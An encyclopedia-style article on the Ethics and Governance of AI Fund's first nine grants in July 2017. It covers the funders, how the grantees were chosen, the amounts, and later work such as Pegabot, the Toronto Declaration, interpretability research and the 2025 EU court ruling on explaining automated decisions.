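# The First Grants of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, July 2017

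## The fund and its nine first grants, January to July 2017

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund was an American philanthropic fund that paid, between 2017 and 2022, for research, teaching and advocacy on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Foundations and technology investors launched it on 10 January 2017 with a stated $27 million. It was based at two university centres in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which it called its anchor institutions. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University works on law and policy for the internet, and the MIT Media Lab is known for combining engineering with design and the social sciences.

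On 10 July 2017 the fund announced its first round of grants, worth $7.6 million, to nine organisations. According to the announcement published by Omidyar Network (2017), one of the funders, the two anchor institutions were to receive $5.9 million. The other $1.7 million was for seven smaller organisations, including one in Hong Kong and one in Rio de Janeiro. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the fund in 2022 for the research firm Caribou Digital, put its total awards at $23,325,884 across 39 grantees, so the first round was about a third of the total.

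### Why the funders created it

The funders argued in Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) that algorithms, mostly out of sight, already affected which news people saw, which loans they could get and what jobs they did. They therefore wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers, faith leaders and policymakers to help shape the technology, along with engineers and companies. Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor who co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, saw "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people". He thought this was sometimes good, because it frees people for other things, and sometimes "profoundly worrisome", because it separates large decisions from human understanding and accountability.

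The launch release listed five questions that the fund might take up: how to explain a complex field to the public, how to design ethical considerations into a product, what controls would limit harm, how to do this without stopping engineers from inventing and making money, and how to bring more kinds of people into the work. Grants outside the United States fit best under the last question, and the fund promised in the release to support projects "both in the United States and internationally".

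The fund's timing owed a good deal to the events of 2016. Etulain and colleagues point to the first fatal crash of a car driving on autopilot, a ProPublica investigation that found racial bias in software used by American law enforcement, and the spread of misinformation on social media around the Brexit vote and the US presidential election. The first round had three initial subjects: media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. These match the events almost one for one, probably not by coincidence.

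Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had also formed the Partnership on AI in 2016 to recommend good practice for the industry. The fund presented its university base as the difference. In Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, from the first half of 2017, the organisers argued that two academic anchor institutions could gather voices that "industry-driven" efforts might not. But one of the fund's two largest donors, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board at the time.

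### Who paid, and who held the money

Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each committed $10 million. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, the arts and American cities, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, added $1 million each, for a total of $27 million at launch.

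In their evaluation, Etulain and colleagues give a smaller total of $26 million raised by 2017. Their list of donors leaves out Pallotta, whose $1 million equals the difference, and they do not explain why. Pallotta may never have paid, or the evaluators may have missed him. They also attribute the Omidyar money to Luminate, a foundation that came out of the same Omidyar group of organisations.

Part of the $27 million was still only pledged when the fund announced its first nine grants. Hewlett Foundation's *The Miami Foundation For The Ethics And Governance Of Artificial Intelligence Fund* (2017), the foundation's grant record, dates its $1,000,000 award to 7 August 2017, four weeks after that announcement and seven months after the launch release counted the money. Nothing suggests that the delay held up the grants, since the other donors' commitments covered the round's $7.6 million several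 times over. But the launch figure was a sum of commitments, not cash in hand in January.

Hewlett's record names The Miami Foundation as the grantee because the fund had no bank account or legal existence of its own. The Miami Foundation, a charity for the Greater Miami area, was the fund's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it held and administered the money. It had done similar work for Knight before. The arrangement left the organisers free to think about research, and it also means that the formal record of who received what is in The Miami Foundation's accounts.

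### Who chose the nine

The organisers said in the fund's FAQ that they were not planning an open call, but that they welcomed discussions with anyone doing relevant research. The fund did not hold its first open competition until 2019, for projects on AI and the news.

According to the launch release, a governing board made up of Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight and the two anchor institutions would distribute the awards. In the FAQ, Knight Foundation instead named eight "principals". Three came from the funders: Hoffman, Omidyar and Alberto Ibargüen, Knight's president. Four came from the anchor institutions: Joichi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab, and Urs Gasser and Zittrain of Berkman Klein. The eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland. It is not clear whether the principals and the promised board were the same body. The principals seem to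 have been the people to persuade, because the anchor institutions wrote a joint proposal in April 2017 and addressed a covering memo to them on 1 June.

Half of the principals worked at the two institutions that received 78% of the first round. The funders had openly named both institutions as the fund's home at the launch, and the two were expected to get most of the early money. But the same few people led the applicants and served as principals, and neither the FAQ nor the July announcement mentions a recusal rule, outside reviewers or a vote.

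The fund chose its first round before it had a more formal structure. In October 2017 it set up a steering committee of 18 members, six of them with votes, and the committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, to coordinate the choice of projects. Etulain and colleagues describe the fund's general approach as a "Silicon Valley mindset" of deciding quickly, responding to openings, and keeping procedure light. They class all awards except the anchors' annual grants and the 2019 competition as "network grants", for which the director and the anchor institutions drew on people they already knew. The fund had no director in July 2017, so the contacts available for the first round were those of the anchors and perhaps of the donors.

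The list of recipients fits that account. Berkman Klein had incubated Digital Asia Hub. ITS Rio was to host a symposium with Berkman Klein on behalf of a worldwide network of internet research centres, and the FAQ had already named members of that network as future research partners. AI Now was planning a public symposium with the fund's help at the Media Lab on 10 July 2017, the day the fund announced the grants. Martin Tisné of Luminate later recalled that in 2016 the field "hadn't taken shape at all", and a fund that wanted to move fast in such a small field would probably have chosen several of the same groups anyway. But the method could not find a good group in, say, Nairobi or Jakarta that nobody at Harvard or MIT had met.

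### What each grant was for

The three initial subjects applied mainly to the anchor institutions. Ibargüen described the whole round as focused on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, but the stated purposes of the seven smaller grants include none of these subjects. Those grants were for broader questions (bias, data protection, hidden labour) or for particular regions.

The anchors were to use the money for work on the three subjects and on problems common to them, such as the global governance of AI and the way automated systems can reinforce existing bias against underserved groups. In their April proposal, they said they hoped to close two gaps, one between the people who build AI systems and those who understand the social and legal consequences, and another between a small circle of experts and the large public that the systems would affect. They planned a joint fellowship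 programme and an AI edition of Assembly, an existing scheme in which technology professionals took a three-week course at Harvard and then had twelve weeks to develop something together.

Two of the European grants concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which was to apply from May 2018. Lawyers and computer scientists were then trying to work out what the law would require of automated decisions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, was to bring both professions together on interpretability, or how far people can understand why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was to write guidelines with the data protection authorities, teach public and private bodies about people's rights to an explanation, and study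 cases in France and Hungary.

The table lists all nine recipients, with their places and purposes as given in the July announcement. The last column shows the total each grantee received from the fund between 2017 and 2022, according to Etulain and colleagues.

| Recipient | Place | Stated purpose in July 2017 | Announced in July 2017 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Media and information quality; social and criminal justice; autonomous vehicles; problems common to all three | $5.9 million, jointly with the Media Lab | $8,314,773 |
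| MIT Media Lab | Cambridge, Massachusetts | The same, as joint anchor institution | $5.9 million, jointly with Berkman Klein | $6,167,663 |
| AI Now | New York | Empirical research on AI in critical infrastructure, especially bias, data collection and healthcare | Share of $1.7 million | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio | Rio de Janeiro | Bring international AI debates to Brazil; projects on AI in Brazil and Latin America; co-host a symposium on AI and inclusion | Share of $1.7 million | $280,021 |
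| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, United Kingdom | Join technical and legal views of interpretability ahead of the GDPR | Share of $1.7 million | $252,291 (through Cambridge in America) |
| Access Now | Brussels | GDPR guidelines with data protection authorities; education on explainability; case studies in France and Hungary | Share of $1.7 million | $200,000 |
| Data & Society | New York | Ethnographic studies of the human labour inside AI systems and why it stays out of sight | Share of $1.7 million | $200,000 |
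| FAT ML | "Global" | A research conference on technical approaches to fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | Share of $1.7 million | $166,714 (through Cornell University) |
| Digital Asia Hub | Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on the cultural, economic and political forces behind AI in Asia; help the fund build a presence there | Share of $1.7 million | $100,000 |

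### How much each one received

The fund published only two amounts for the first round, and no individual grants. It is tempting to fill the gap with the lifetime totals, but for the seven smaller grantees the sums do not match:

$662,000 + $280,021 + $252,291 + $200,000 + $200,000 + $166,714 + $100,000 = $1,861,026

That is $161,026 more than the announced $1.7 million. Rounding could account for at most $50,000 of the difference, leaving about $111,000 unexplained. At least one of the seven must have received money from the fund outside the first round.

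AI Now is the most likely recipient of the extra money. Etulain and colleagues cite two final reports from it, one on the 2017 symposium, dated December 2017, and another dated March 2019, which suggests two grants. The organisers had also promised support for the symposium in the FAQ, before the first round existed. For ITS Rio and Access Now, the evaluators cite a single final report each, dated July 2018, as would be expected if each received only a one-year grant from the first round. This evidence is circumstantial, and the extra money could have gone to someone else.

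If the fund paid the grants as announced and the evaluators' totals are complete, no grantee's first-round grant can exceed its lifetime total. Together, the lifetime totals exceed the announced sum by at most about $211,000 (if the true sum was $1.65 million), so each first-round grant was at most that much smaller than the grantee's lifetime total. AI Now therefore received between $451,000 and $662,000 in the first round, the largest of the seven grants even at the low end of that range. Digital Asia Hub received at most $100,000, but its minimum can't be determined this way.

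The split between Harvard and MIT is just as unclear. Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* and MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* both give $5.9 million as a joint figure. The fund paid the anchors in annual grants, three to Berkman Klein and two to the Media Lab. Dividing each lifetime total by the number of grants gives about $2.77 million a year for Berkman Klein and $3.08 million for the Media Lab, which add up to $5.86 million and round to the announced $5.9 million. A nearly even split, with the Media Lab slightly ahead, therefore fits the known figures well, though other splits would fit too if the annual grants varied in size.

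The Miami Foundation's tax returns for 2017 and 2018 should show the payments to Harvard, MIT and the American grantees, and at least the size of those to Asia and South America. An American charity reports its larger domestic grants by recipient in Schedule I of its annual return, Form 990, and its foreign grants by region in Schedule F. Searches for the two returns found only the foundation's filings for 2016 and 2024, and the amounts of the individual first-round grants remain unknown.

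### Where the money went

Little of the first-round money went outside the North Atlantic. Digital Asia Hub and ITS Rio together received at most $380,021, or 5% of the $7.6 million, and, by the limits above, at least about $169,000, or just over 2%. With the maximum amounts for Cambridge and Brussels included, recipients outside the United States received at most $832,312, or 11%. Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had no grantee.

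The grantees' locations are not clear-cut in these figures. The Leverhulme Centre's money went through Cambridge in America, the University of Cambridge's American fundraising charity. FAT ML, which the announcement lists as "Global", received its grant through Cornell University in New York State. The announcement puts Access Now in Brussels, but Etulain and colleagues count six of the fund's 39 grantees as based abroad and place none of them on the European mainland.

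A recipient's address also doesn't reliably show where it worked. Berkman Klein, at Harvard, had a much larger grant and co-hosted the symposium in Rio, so some of that grant presumably paid for work in Brazil, though the published figures don't show how much.

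## Work in Asia and Latin America since 2017

Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong and ITS Rio in Brazil worked on AI mostly through events and courses, which often left little record beyond a programme and a head count. ITS Rio also built software that anyone could try. Both organisations had other funding, and the Hub had started its work on AI more than seven months before the fund announced its first round, so the grants cannot explain all their work in these years.

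### Asian workshops before the grant

Digital Asia Hub, which studies the internet and society in Asia, opened its "AI in Asia" series in Hong Kong on 21 November 2016. A workshop on ethics and safety followed in Seoul on 16 December, and one on AI for social good in Tokyo on 6 and 7 March 2017. The Hub thanked many supporters, including Google's Asia-Pacific arm, the Supreme Court of South Korea and two bodies at the University of Hong Kong, but not the fund, which launched only in January 2017.

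It is harder to tell whether the fund supported a fourth meeting, an invitation-only workshop that Berkman Klein held in Seoul with the Hub and Korean partners on 23 June 2017, seventeen days before the fund announced its grants. The organisers described the workshop as part of the fund in an internal draft memo, Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2017), but Etulain and colleagues date Berkman Klein's first grant agreement to 18 September 2017. Either the fund covered the costs later, or the organisers were describing planned funding.

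The 35 participants came from governments, companies, universities and civil society in Asia and the United States. They worried most about an "AI Divide" between people who have data and understand the technology and people who don't. The Chinese company Tencent had surveyed more than 3,000 of its employees and found a large knowledge gap even among them. Language gave some Asian researchers an advantage, because Chinese and Japanese researchers who knew English could read American work, while few Americans could read theirs. South Koreans complained that their country collected too little data to develop AI well, whereas large Chinese companies shared their data with research institutes.

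Participants proposed a worldwide repository of AI research, short courses for decision-makers and free online teaching for everyone else. They also wanted a global framework or body for AI governance but, according to the Berkman Klein Center, nobody mentioned a specific regulatory framework.

### What speakers argued after the grant

Digital Asia Hub's first AI event after July 2017 was a roundtable on AI and trust in Hong Kong, held alongside the 39th international conference of privacy commissioners. The Hub dates it to 27 September 2018, but the year must be 2017, because the Hub elsewhere describes a December 2017 session as its follow-up. The ten speakers included Carlos Affonso Souza of ITS Rio and Urs Gasser of Berkman Klein, so the roundtable brought together three first-round grantees within three months of the announcement. The Hub published the speakers' names and the questions,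 but no summary of what they said.

In December 2017 the Hub held two sessions in Geneva at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. The first was a roundtable on AI and governance with a keynote by J. Nathan Matias, whose research project CivilServant also received money from the fund. The second, on 20 December, presented lessons from the Asian workshops to 50 or 60 people and is much better documented.

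Malavika Jayaram, the Hub's executive director, chaired that session and wrote the official report on it. Her central complaint in *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (Jayaram, 2017) is that Western stories about AI are often imposed on a region where they don't fit. According to the session's captions (Internet Governance Forum, *Artificial Intelligence in Asia*, 2017), she gave the example of distraught Japanese owners who held temple funerals for their robot dogs after Sony stopped supporting the dogs in 2014. She also cited a speaker at one of the Korean events, who had argued that people in the region had always lived with other intelligences, such as spirits and gods, and would not find a talking machine alien. She admitted that this ease had a drawback, since the organisers often had to remind participants to worry about privacy and security at all.

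Vidushi Marda, a lawyer then at the free-speech organisation Article 19, argued that Western debates on data protection are about how others might exploit people's data, while people in India worry more that their data will be left out. One result, according to Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, was that Indian health start-ups couldn't get suitable local data, so many built their prototypes on American or British data, which often suited Indian conditions badly.

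Jac sm Kee of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, pointed to the opposite danger, that being included in the data can harm people. Biometric identity schemes can threaten people whose gender or group the state does not recognise or actively discriminates against. Jayaram called this a paradox, because people lose if the data leave them out but may also lose if the data include them and reinforce existing policies. Kee's worry about misuse would be familiar to European privacy campaigners, so Asia and the West seem to differ more in emphasis than in kind.

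KS Park of Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, argued that Asian governments talked about AI as a means of economic growth and neglected its social uses, although social welfare in Asia was less developed than in Europe and growth alone might not reduce inequality. Many Asian countries were still writing their data protection laws, and Park saw an opportunity to make more data open to everyone, an aim he called "data socialism", so that fewer companies could keep it to themselves. Danit Gal of Peking University criticised talk of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China, partly because China is itself a large and fragmented market.

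Much of this rested on case studies and workshop conversations, and a panel of seven can't establish what people in India or Malaysia mostly fear. Still, the points about missing data and unfinished laws were specific enough for others to test. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (2017), an outside summary, also records Marda's and Park's arguments, so the Hub's own account is not the only source for the main points.

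### The Hub's later events and unfinished publications

In 2018 the Hub and Berkman Klein brought 35 experts to Hong Kong for an Asia Pacific–US workshop, with a United Nations University institute and a policy institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants compared indices of AI progress and discussed how to measure social effects and rebuild trust. The write-up in Berkman Klein's *Global AI Dialogue Series* recommends judging AI by its impact on society as well as by market figures, and it divides responsibility for the risks between users, industry and government. It also reports that the participants did not agree on the best way forward.

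On 11 and 12 January 2019 Digital Asia Hub held FAT/Asia at the University of Hong Kong, a regional counterpart to the FAT ML meetings. The Hub called it the first FAT/Asia conference and limited it to research and developments from the region. According to Digital Watch's *Fairness, Accountability, Transparency (FAT)/Asia Conference*, speakers discussed bias, transparency and the geopolitics of AI, and the conference considered a paper by Marda on the limits of data-driven technologies. The Hub was now using the vocabulary of an American-led research field. Marda had already warned in Geneva that transparency alone does not produce fairness, and that fairness is hard for lawyers to define and harder still for programmers.

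The published accounts connect the fund with only two of these events. Jayaram mentioned the grant in Geneva, and Digital Asia Hub thanked the fund and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, for supporting FAT/Asia. Digital Watch also names both as partners in that conference. The descriptions of the trust roundtable and the Asia Pacific–US workshop do not mention the fund, but this is weak evidence that it paid for neither, because Digital Asia Hub also left it off the list of supporters in an overview of its 2016–2019 AI series, which included FAT/Asia. The Asia Pacific–US workshop was also part of the dialogue series that Berkman Klein had described as belonging to the fund. The fund therefore probably helped with more than one conference, but the Hub's $100,000 would not have covered much of two years of events in several countries. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind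 were among the other supporters, so this work was not independent of industry in the way the fund's organisers had hoped.

The Hub also promised several publications. It announced a white paper for the end of the first three workshops, and in Geneva Jayaram added a set of Asian case studies, essays imagining non-Western futures with AI, and an "AI cookbook" of recipes for good policy. The Hub's overview lists no white paper, case studies or cookbook. They may have come out under other titles, but an organisation has little reason to leave finished work off its own summary. The overview does include *Drones and Dreams*, a collection of science fiction stories similar to the promised essays.

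Jayaram had announced plans for more events, including a meeting in Indonesia on hate speech and automated moderation. On 21 August 2018, the Hub brought more than 50 experts to Jakarta for a symposium on disinformation and trust.

Etulain and colleagues also list a public exhibition of AI art among the Hub's activities under the grant. At its Hong Kong workshop in November 2016, before the fund existed, the Hub held a pop-up show of art made with AI or critical of it. Unless there was a second exhibition, the evaluators credited the fund with something that others had paid for.

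The evaluators report two more institutional results in the region, relying on Berkman Klein's account for both. In a January 2019 report to the fund, Berkman Klein wrote that it had played a key role in creating a centre for AI and data governance at Singapore Management University's law school and a Thai branch of the Hub. The evaluators include no account from the Singapore centre and don't explain what the role was, so it could have been anything from informal advice to design and fundraising.

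The Hub was still active when the fund closed in 2022. In January 2023 it published a series of roundtables on the future of online platforms and an interview about automated decision-making in China. AI had become one of several subjects the Hub covered, and nothing links this later work to the 2017 grant.

### ITS Rio's symposium and teaching

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) made a complaint much like Jayaram's. In its July 2018 final report to the fund, it wrote that organisations in the Global North dominated policy debates about AI and that the Global South needed a larger part in them.

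Its most visible attempt to change this was the Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion, which it hosted with Berkman Klein in Rio in November 2017. Etulain and colleagues count more than 170 participants from over 40 countries across three days, roughly five times the attendance of the Seoul dialogue. The symposium took up a subject from Seoul, where participants had used "inclusion" to mean both access to the benefits of AI and a voice in how others develop it. The organisers had posted background resources online in September, and the evaluators list these among the fund's published outputs. A meeting of that size and range would have been hard to hold in Rio without outside money, but attendance figures don't show whether it changed what anyone did afterwards.

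ITS Rio also ran a live online course on AI and ethics twice, with 190 students, and another on AI, open data and health, with more than 50. It taught with Digital Asia Hub at a summer school on disinformation. This is the clearest case of two smaller grantees working together, though the fund made no official effort to connect its projects. The evaluators do not report how many students finished the courses or how they used what they learned.

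ITS Rio set up a working group on AI with members from government and business, and trained Brazilian officials on bots and fake news. It is unknown how many officials were trained or which agencies they came from. If the final report of July 2018 covers the training, then the training took place before Brazil's presidential election that October, when bots and fake news were an urgent subject.

### Pegabot and Atrapabot

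As a software counterpart to the training, ITS Rio and another Brazilian organisation, the Instituto Tecnologia & Equidade, built Pegabot (roughly "catch the bot"). This free website estimates the likelihood that a program runs a given account on Twitter, now X. Civic Tech Field Guide (2022), a directory of such tools, gives its launch date as March 2018.

The user enters an account name and the tool returns a percentage. In a tutorial in *Ferramentas para Enfrentamento à Desinformação*, Cerqueira (2020) tests his own account and gets 28%, which he reads as a low probability of automation. The tool takes one account at a time and cannot analyse suspended accounts or private posts. Anyone may inspect its source code.

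Santos, Ituassu and colleagues, in *Das milícias digitais ao comportamento coordenado*, a paper partly by ITS Rio staff, explain how a later version reached its percentage. It collected an account's public details and up to 200 of its latest posts, and then made four assessments:

- **Profile:** the length of the name, the description, and the numbers of followers, followed accounts, posts and favourites.
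- **Network:** the hashtags and mentions in the posts. An account that interacts a great deal and keeps to one topic tends to score higher.
- **Sentiment:** the emotional tone of the posts, from a dictionary that gives each word a score. The more neutral the account, the less likely the tool is to call it a bot.
- **Timing:** how often the account posts, when its owner created it and how many posts it has made in all.

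The program then combined the four into one percentage. The paper gives neither the formula nor an error rate. It compares the results of different methods with one another, but measuring an error rate would have required testing Pegabot on accounts already known to be human or automated and counting its mistakes. Without such a test, a score of 28% on Pegabot's scale does not mean that 28 of every 100 similar accounts are bots.

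The study shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Santos and colleagues examined accounts that had replied to candidates in the 2020 mayoral run-offs in five Brazilian state capitals. Two large clusters stood out among the hashtags, one used to attack the press and opponents of President Jair Bolsonaro and the other to support left-wing candidates. The first cluster had more than twice as many bots as the second when accounts were judged by timing, by profile or by the combined score, but only about 1.4 times as many by network and about 1.5 times as many by sentiment. A journalist who relied on a single measure could therefore have reported a very different imbalance depending on the one chosen. These figures are counts, not rates, so part of the gap could come from the sizes of the clusters.

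Outside criticism has been fairly mild. Lourenço (2024), in *Social Robots*, compared four detection tools and found that Pegabot used less information than Botometer, an American tool whose makers had described their method more fully in scientific publications. He also warned that all such tools struggle with accounts run jointly by a person and a program. He writes that an account with a neutral sentiment score is more likely to be a bot, while Santos and colleagues write the opposite. As ITS Rio staff, they should know the tool better than he does, though he may have been describing an earlier version. Neither view is obviously right, since a program that reposts headlines would look neutral and one that insults politicians would not.

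Atrapabot is the Spanish-language version, which Etulain and colleagues describe as a tool for Mexico. Its guide, *Proyecto Atrapabot* (Cerqueira, 2020), closely follows the Brazilian tutorial, including the same test account and 28% figure. Cerqueira does not mention a new word list, although a dictionary-based sentiment score would need one for Spanish.

It is uncertain who paid for the two tools. Etulain and colleagues include both among the products that grantees developed or expanded with the fund's support. But ITS Rio's project page, *PegaBot*, names the European Union as sponsor, and Santos and colleagues thank the European Union for financing the project. On this evidence, the fund paid for part of Pegabot at most. It may have helped with the first version, since the March 2018 launch falls within the likely period of its grant, and the European Union may have helped with later ones.

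The public website had stopped working properly by 2024. Lourenço found errors that he traced to X's new restrictions on access to its data. ITS Rio has kept the name for Pegabot in Digital Defense, a project that aims to protect journalists and activists from professional disinformation campaigns. It also runs Redes de Proteção, a project on the safety of children and adolescents online.

### Brazil's AI strategy and AI bill

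Brazil's main decisions on AI came years after the grant. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2021. The Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

There is no evidence that the Rio symposium or the training of officials influenced these decisions. Etulain and colleagues looked for changes in national and local policy that grantees could link to their work, and found them only in North America. They were writing a year after the strategy, so they could have recorded a contribution to it from ITS Rio if the institute had reported one, but their evaluation came too early to cover the bill. As a Brazilian institute that specialises in technology policy, ITS Rio may well have taken part in the debate on the strategy or the bill, but it could have done so without the grant that supported its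 work in 2017 and 2018.

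## Work in Europe, Canada and international bodies since 2017

In Brazil and much of Asia, the grantees worked before legislation was in place. In Europe, the EU had already adopted the GDPR in 2016. The law left open how much an organisation must explain when its computer makes a decision about someone, and Access Now and the Leverhulme Centre both received grants to work on that question.

### The right to an explanation

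Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

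The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. The recital is part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford argued that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision, only to a general description of how a system works. Others read "meaningful information" more broadly, since it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

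Machine learning makes the broader reading difficult to satisfy. A traditional credit score can be a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is a fixed weight, so the lender can say how many points each fact added or took away. A neural network passes the same facts through many layers of calculation. The effect of income then depends on age, address and all the other facts, and no single weight belongs to income. The lender could publish every weight in the network without helping the applicant understand the decision. A simpler account would be easier to follow but might not match what the network does.

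Berkman Klein also worked on how to explain AI decisions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which Etulain and colleagues list among the fund's outputs, argued that an explanation can be given without describing a system's inner workings. It could identify the main factors in a decision, show whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or account for why two similar cases came out differently. To test a change, an organisation only has to rerun the system with one fact altered, which doesn't require revealing its design.

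### Access Now's advice and guides

Access Now mainly advised legislators and regulators. In 2017 it took part in the European Commission's annual review of the Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, and commented on people's right to object to automated decisions. It also testified in the European Parliament on a proposed e-Privacy Regulation for electronic communications. According to Etulain and colleagues, the lead negotiators acknowledged its recommendations in a later report. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020, and the e-Privacy Regulation never became law.

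Access Now also sent comments to Austria and Hungary on their laws to accompany the GDPR. As an EU regulation, the GDPR applies without national legislation, but it leaves governments some choices, including whether to permit more kinds of automated decision under Article 22. The evaluators do not report what Access Now recommended or whether either country changed its bill.

Access Now published *A User Guide to Data Protection in the European Union* in July 2018 to inform the public about their rights and how to exercise them. The evaluators also mention policy guides for lawmakers. One of these is probably *Creating a Data Protection Framework* (January 2018), which drew lessons from the GDPR for legislators in other countries.

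The July 2017 announcement had promised that Access Now would write guidelines with data protection authorities and produce case studies in France and Hungary. Access Now helped coordinate the privacy commissioners' conference in Hong Kong that September, alongside which Digital Asia Hub held its roundtable on trust. But the evaluators' description of the grant mentions no joint guidelines or case studies, and the only two publications they list under Access Now's name are the user guide and the Toronto Declaration. Their list is a sample, so the case studies may exist. They may instead have become advice, since Access Now advised the French on their AI strategy and commented on Hungary's law. It reported the French consultation in December 2017, three months before France presented its strategy.

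Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now told the evaluators that the grant had put the organisation at the forefront of European civil society on AI. By its own account, Access Now was the only digital rights group in the European Commission's AI expert group. It also joined the industry-founded Partnership on AI, but resigned in October 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed the attitudes of its corporate members.

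### The Toronto Declaration

Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration on 16 May 2018, at the opening of RightsCon, Access Now's conference on digital rights (Access Now, 2018). Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed it by the launch, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018).

The declaration applies international human rights law to machine learning and focuses on discrimination. The full text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, acknowledges that the technology can harm many other rights, such as privacy, free expression and access to an effective remedy.

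They ask states to check systems for discrimination before and throughout their use, to disclose where they use machine learning, and to let independent experts examine the systems. States should avoid "black box" systems that nobody can properly hold to account, and should not use them at all where the risks are high. They should also regulate private companies' use of machine learning.

The drafters ask companies to look for possible discriminatory outcomes, act to prevent them, track whether the action works, and be open about all of this. If a company judges the risk of discrimination too high, or cannot reduce it, it should not deploy the system in that setting. People harmed by a system should be able to obtain redress.

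The declaration is stricter on opaque systems than the GDPR, which generally lets an organisation use a system that is hard to explain if it meets its other duties. But the declaration is not binding. Access Now invited governments and companies to sign it, and Amnesty International and Access Now report on its website that it has been widely endorsed by the human rights community, the group most likely to agree with it already. Hidvegi called the declaration one of the keys to Access Now's later success because the organisation could use it to convince others. That is plausible for a lobbying group, but she gave the evaluators no example of a law or company policy that changed as a result.

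### The Leverhulme Centre's research on interpretability

The Leverhulme Centre held several workshops on what the GDPR required regarding interpretability. Etulain and colleagues give no attendance figures or conclusions, so the workshops are harder to judge than the technical research, and it is hard to say whether the lawyers and computer scientists agreed on anything.

In *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* (2018), Tameem Adel, Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller studied representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input before giving an answer. These numbers rarely correspond to features a person would name. If the input is a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, such features would include the slant or thickness of the stroke. Earlier researchers had trained networks to be accurate and interpretable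 at the same time, which could reduce accuracy and didn't help with networks already in use.

Adel and colleagues' first method leaves the existing network alone and translates its representation. Call the original list z and the translated list u:

u = f(z)

People label a limited number of examples with properties that matter to them, and the program learns a reversible translation f from z to u that lines up parts of u with those properties. Because z can always be recovered from u, g(f⁻¹(u)) is exactly the same as the network's original answer, g(z), and the translation does not reduce accuracy. In an extension of the method, the program picks the examples that would be most useful to label next, and a person guides what "interpretable" means by labeling them.

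Their second method trains a new representation to keep as much information as possible about the labelled properties while compressing everything else. The two methods gave the best results then known on three datasets.

This would solve only part of the problem for a borrower who was refused a loan. The translated list could show that a network had detected something like "unstable income", but how the list led to the refusal might be as hard to follow as before. The method also depends on labels, so it may miss a property that nobody thought to label. A regulator could use such research to inspect a system, but it would not produce the explanation that a customer needs.

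### The Court of Justice's ruling of 2025

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled much of the legal argument on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court enforcing this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

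The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

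Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain simply by claiming trade secrecy either. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Austria's data protection law was one of the two on which Access Now had commented, but it is not known whether the organization objected to this clause.

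This is close to the broader reading of 2017. It also gives companies with complex models a workable way to comply, since they can rerun a model with changed data without understanding every part of it. Companies still have to choose which changes to report. A network may respond to hundreds of combinations of facts, and a company could pick the ones that look most reasonable.

Nothing links the ruling to either grant. The suggestion about varying the data resembles one of the tests that Doshi-Velez and colleagues had proposed with Berkman Klein, but Wachter and others published a similar idea at about the same time.

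### A pending change to the GDPR

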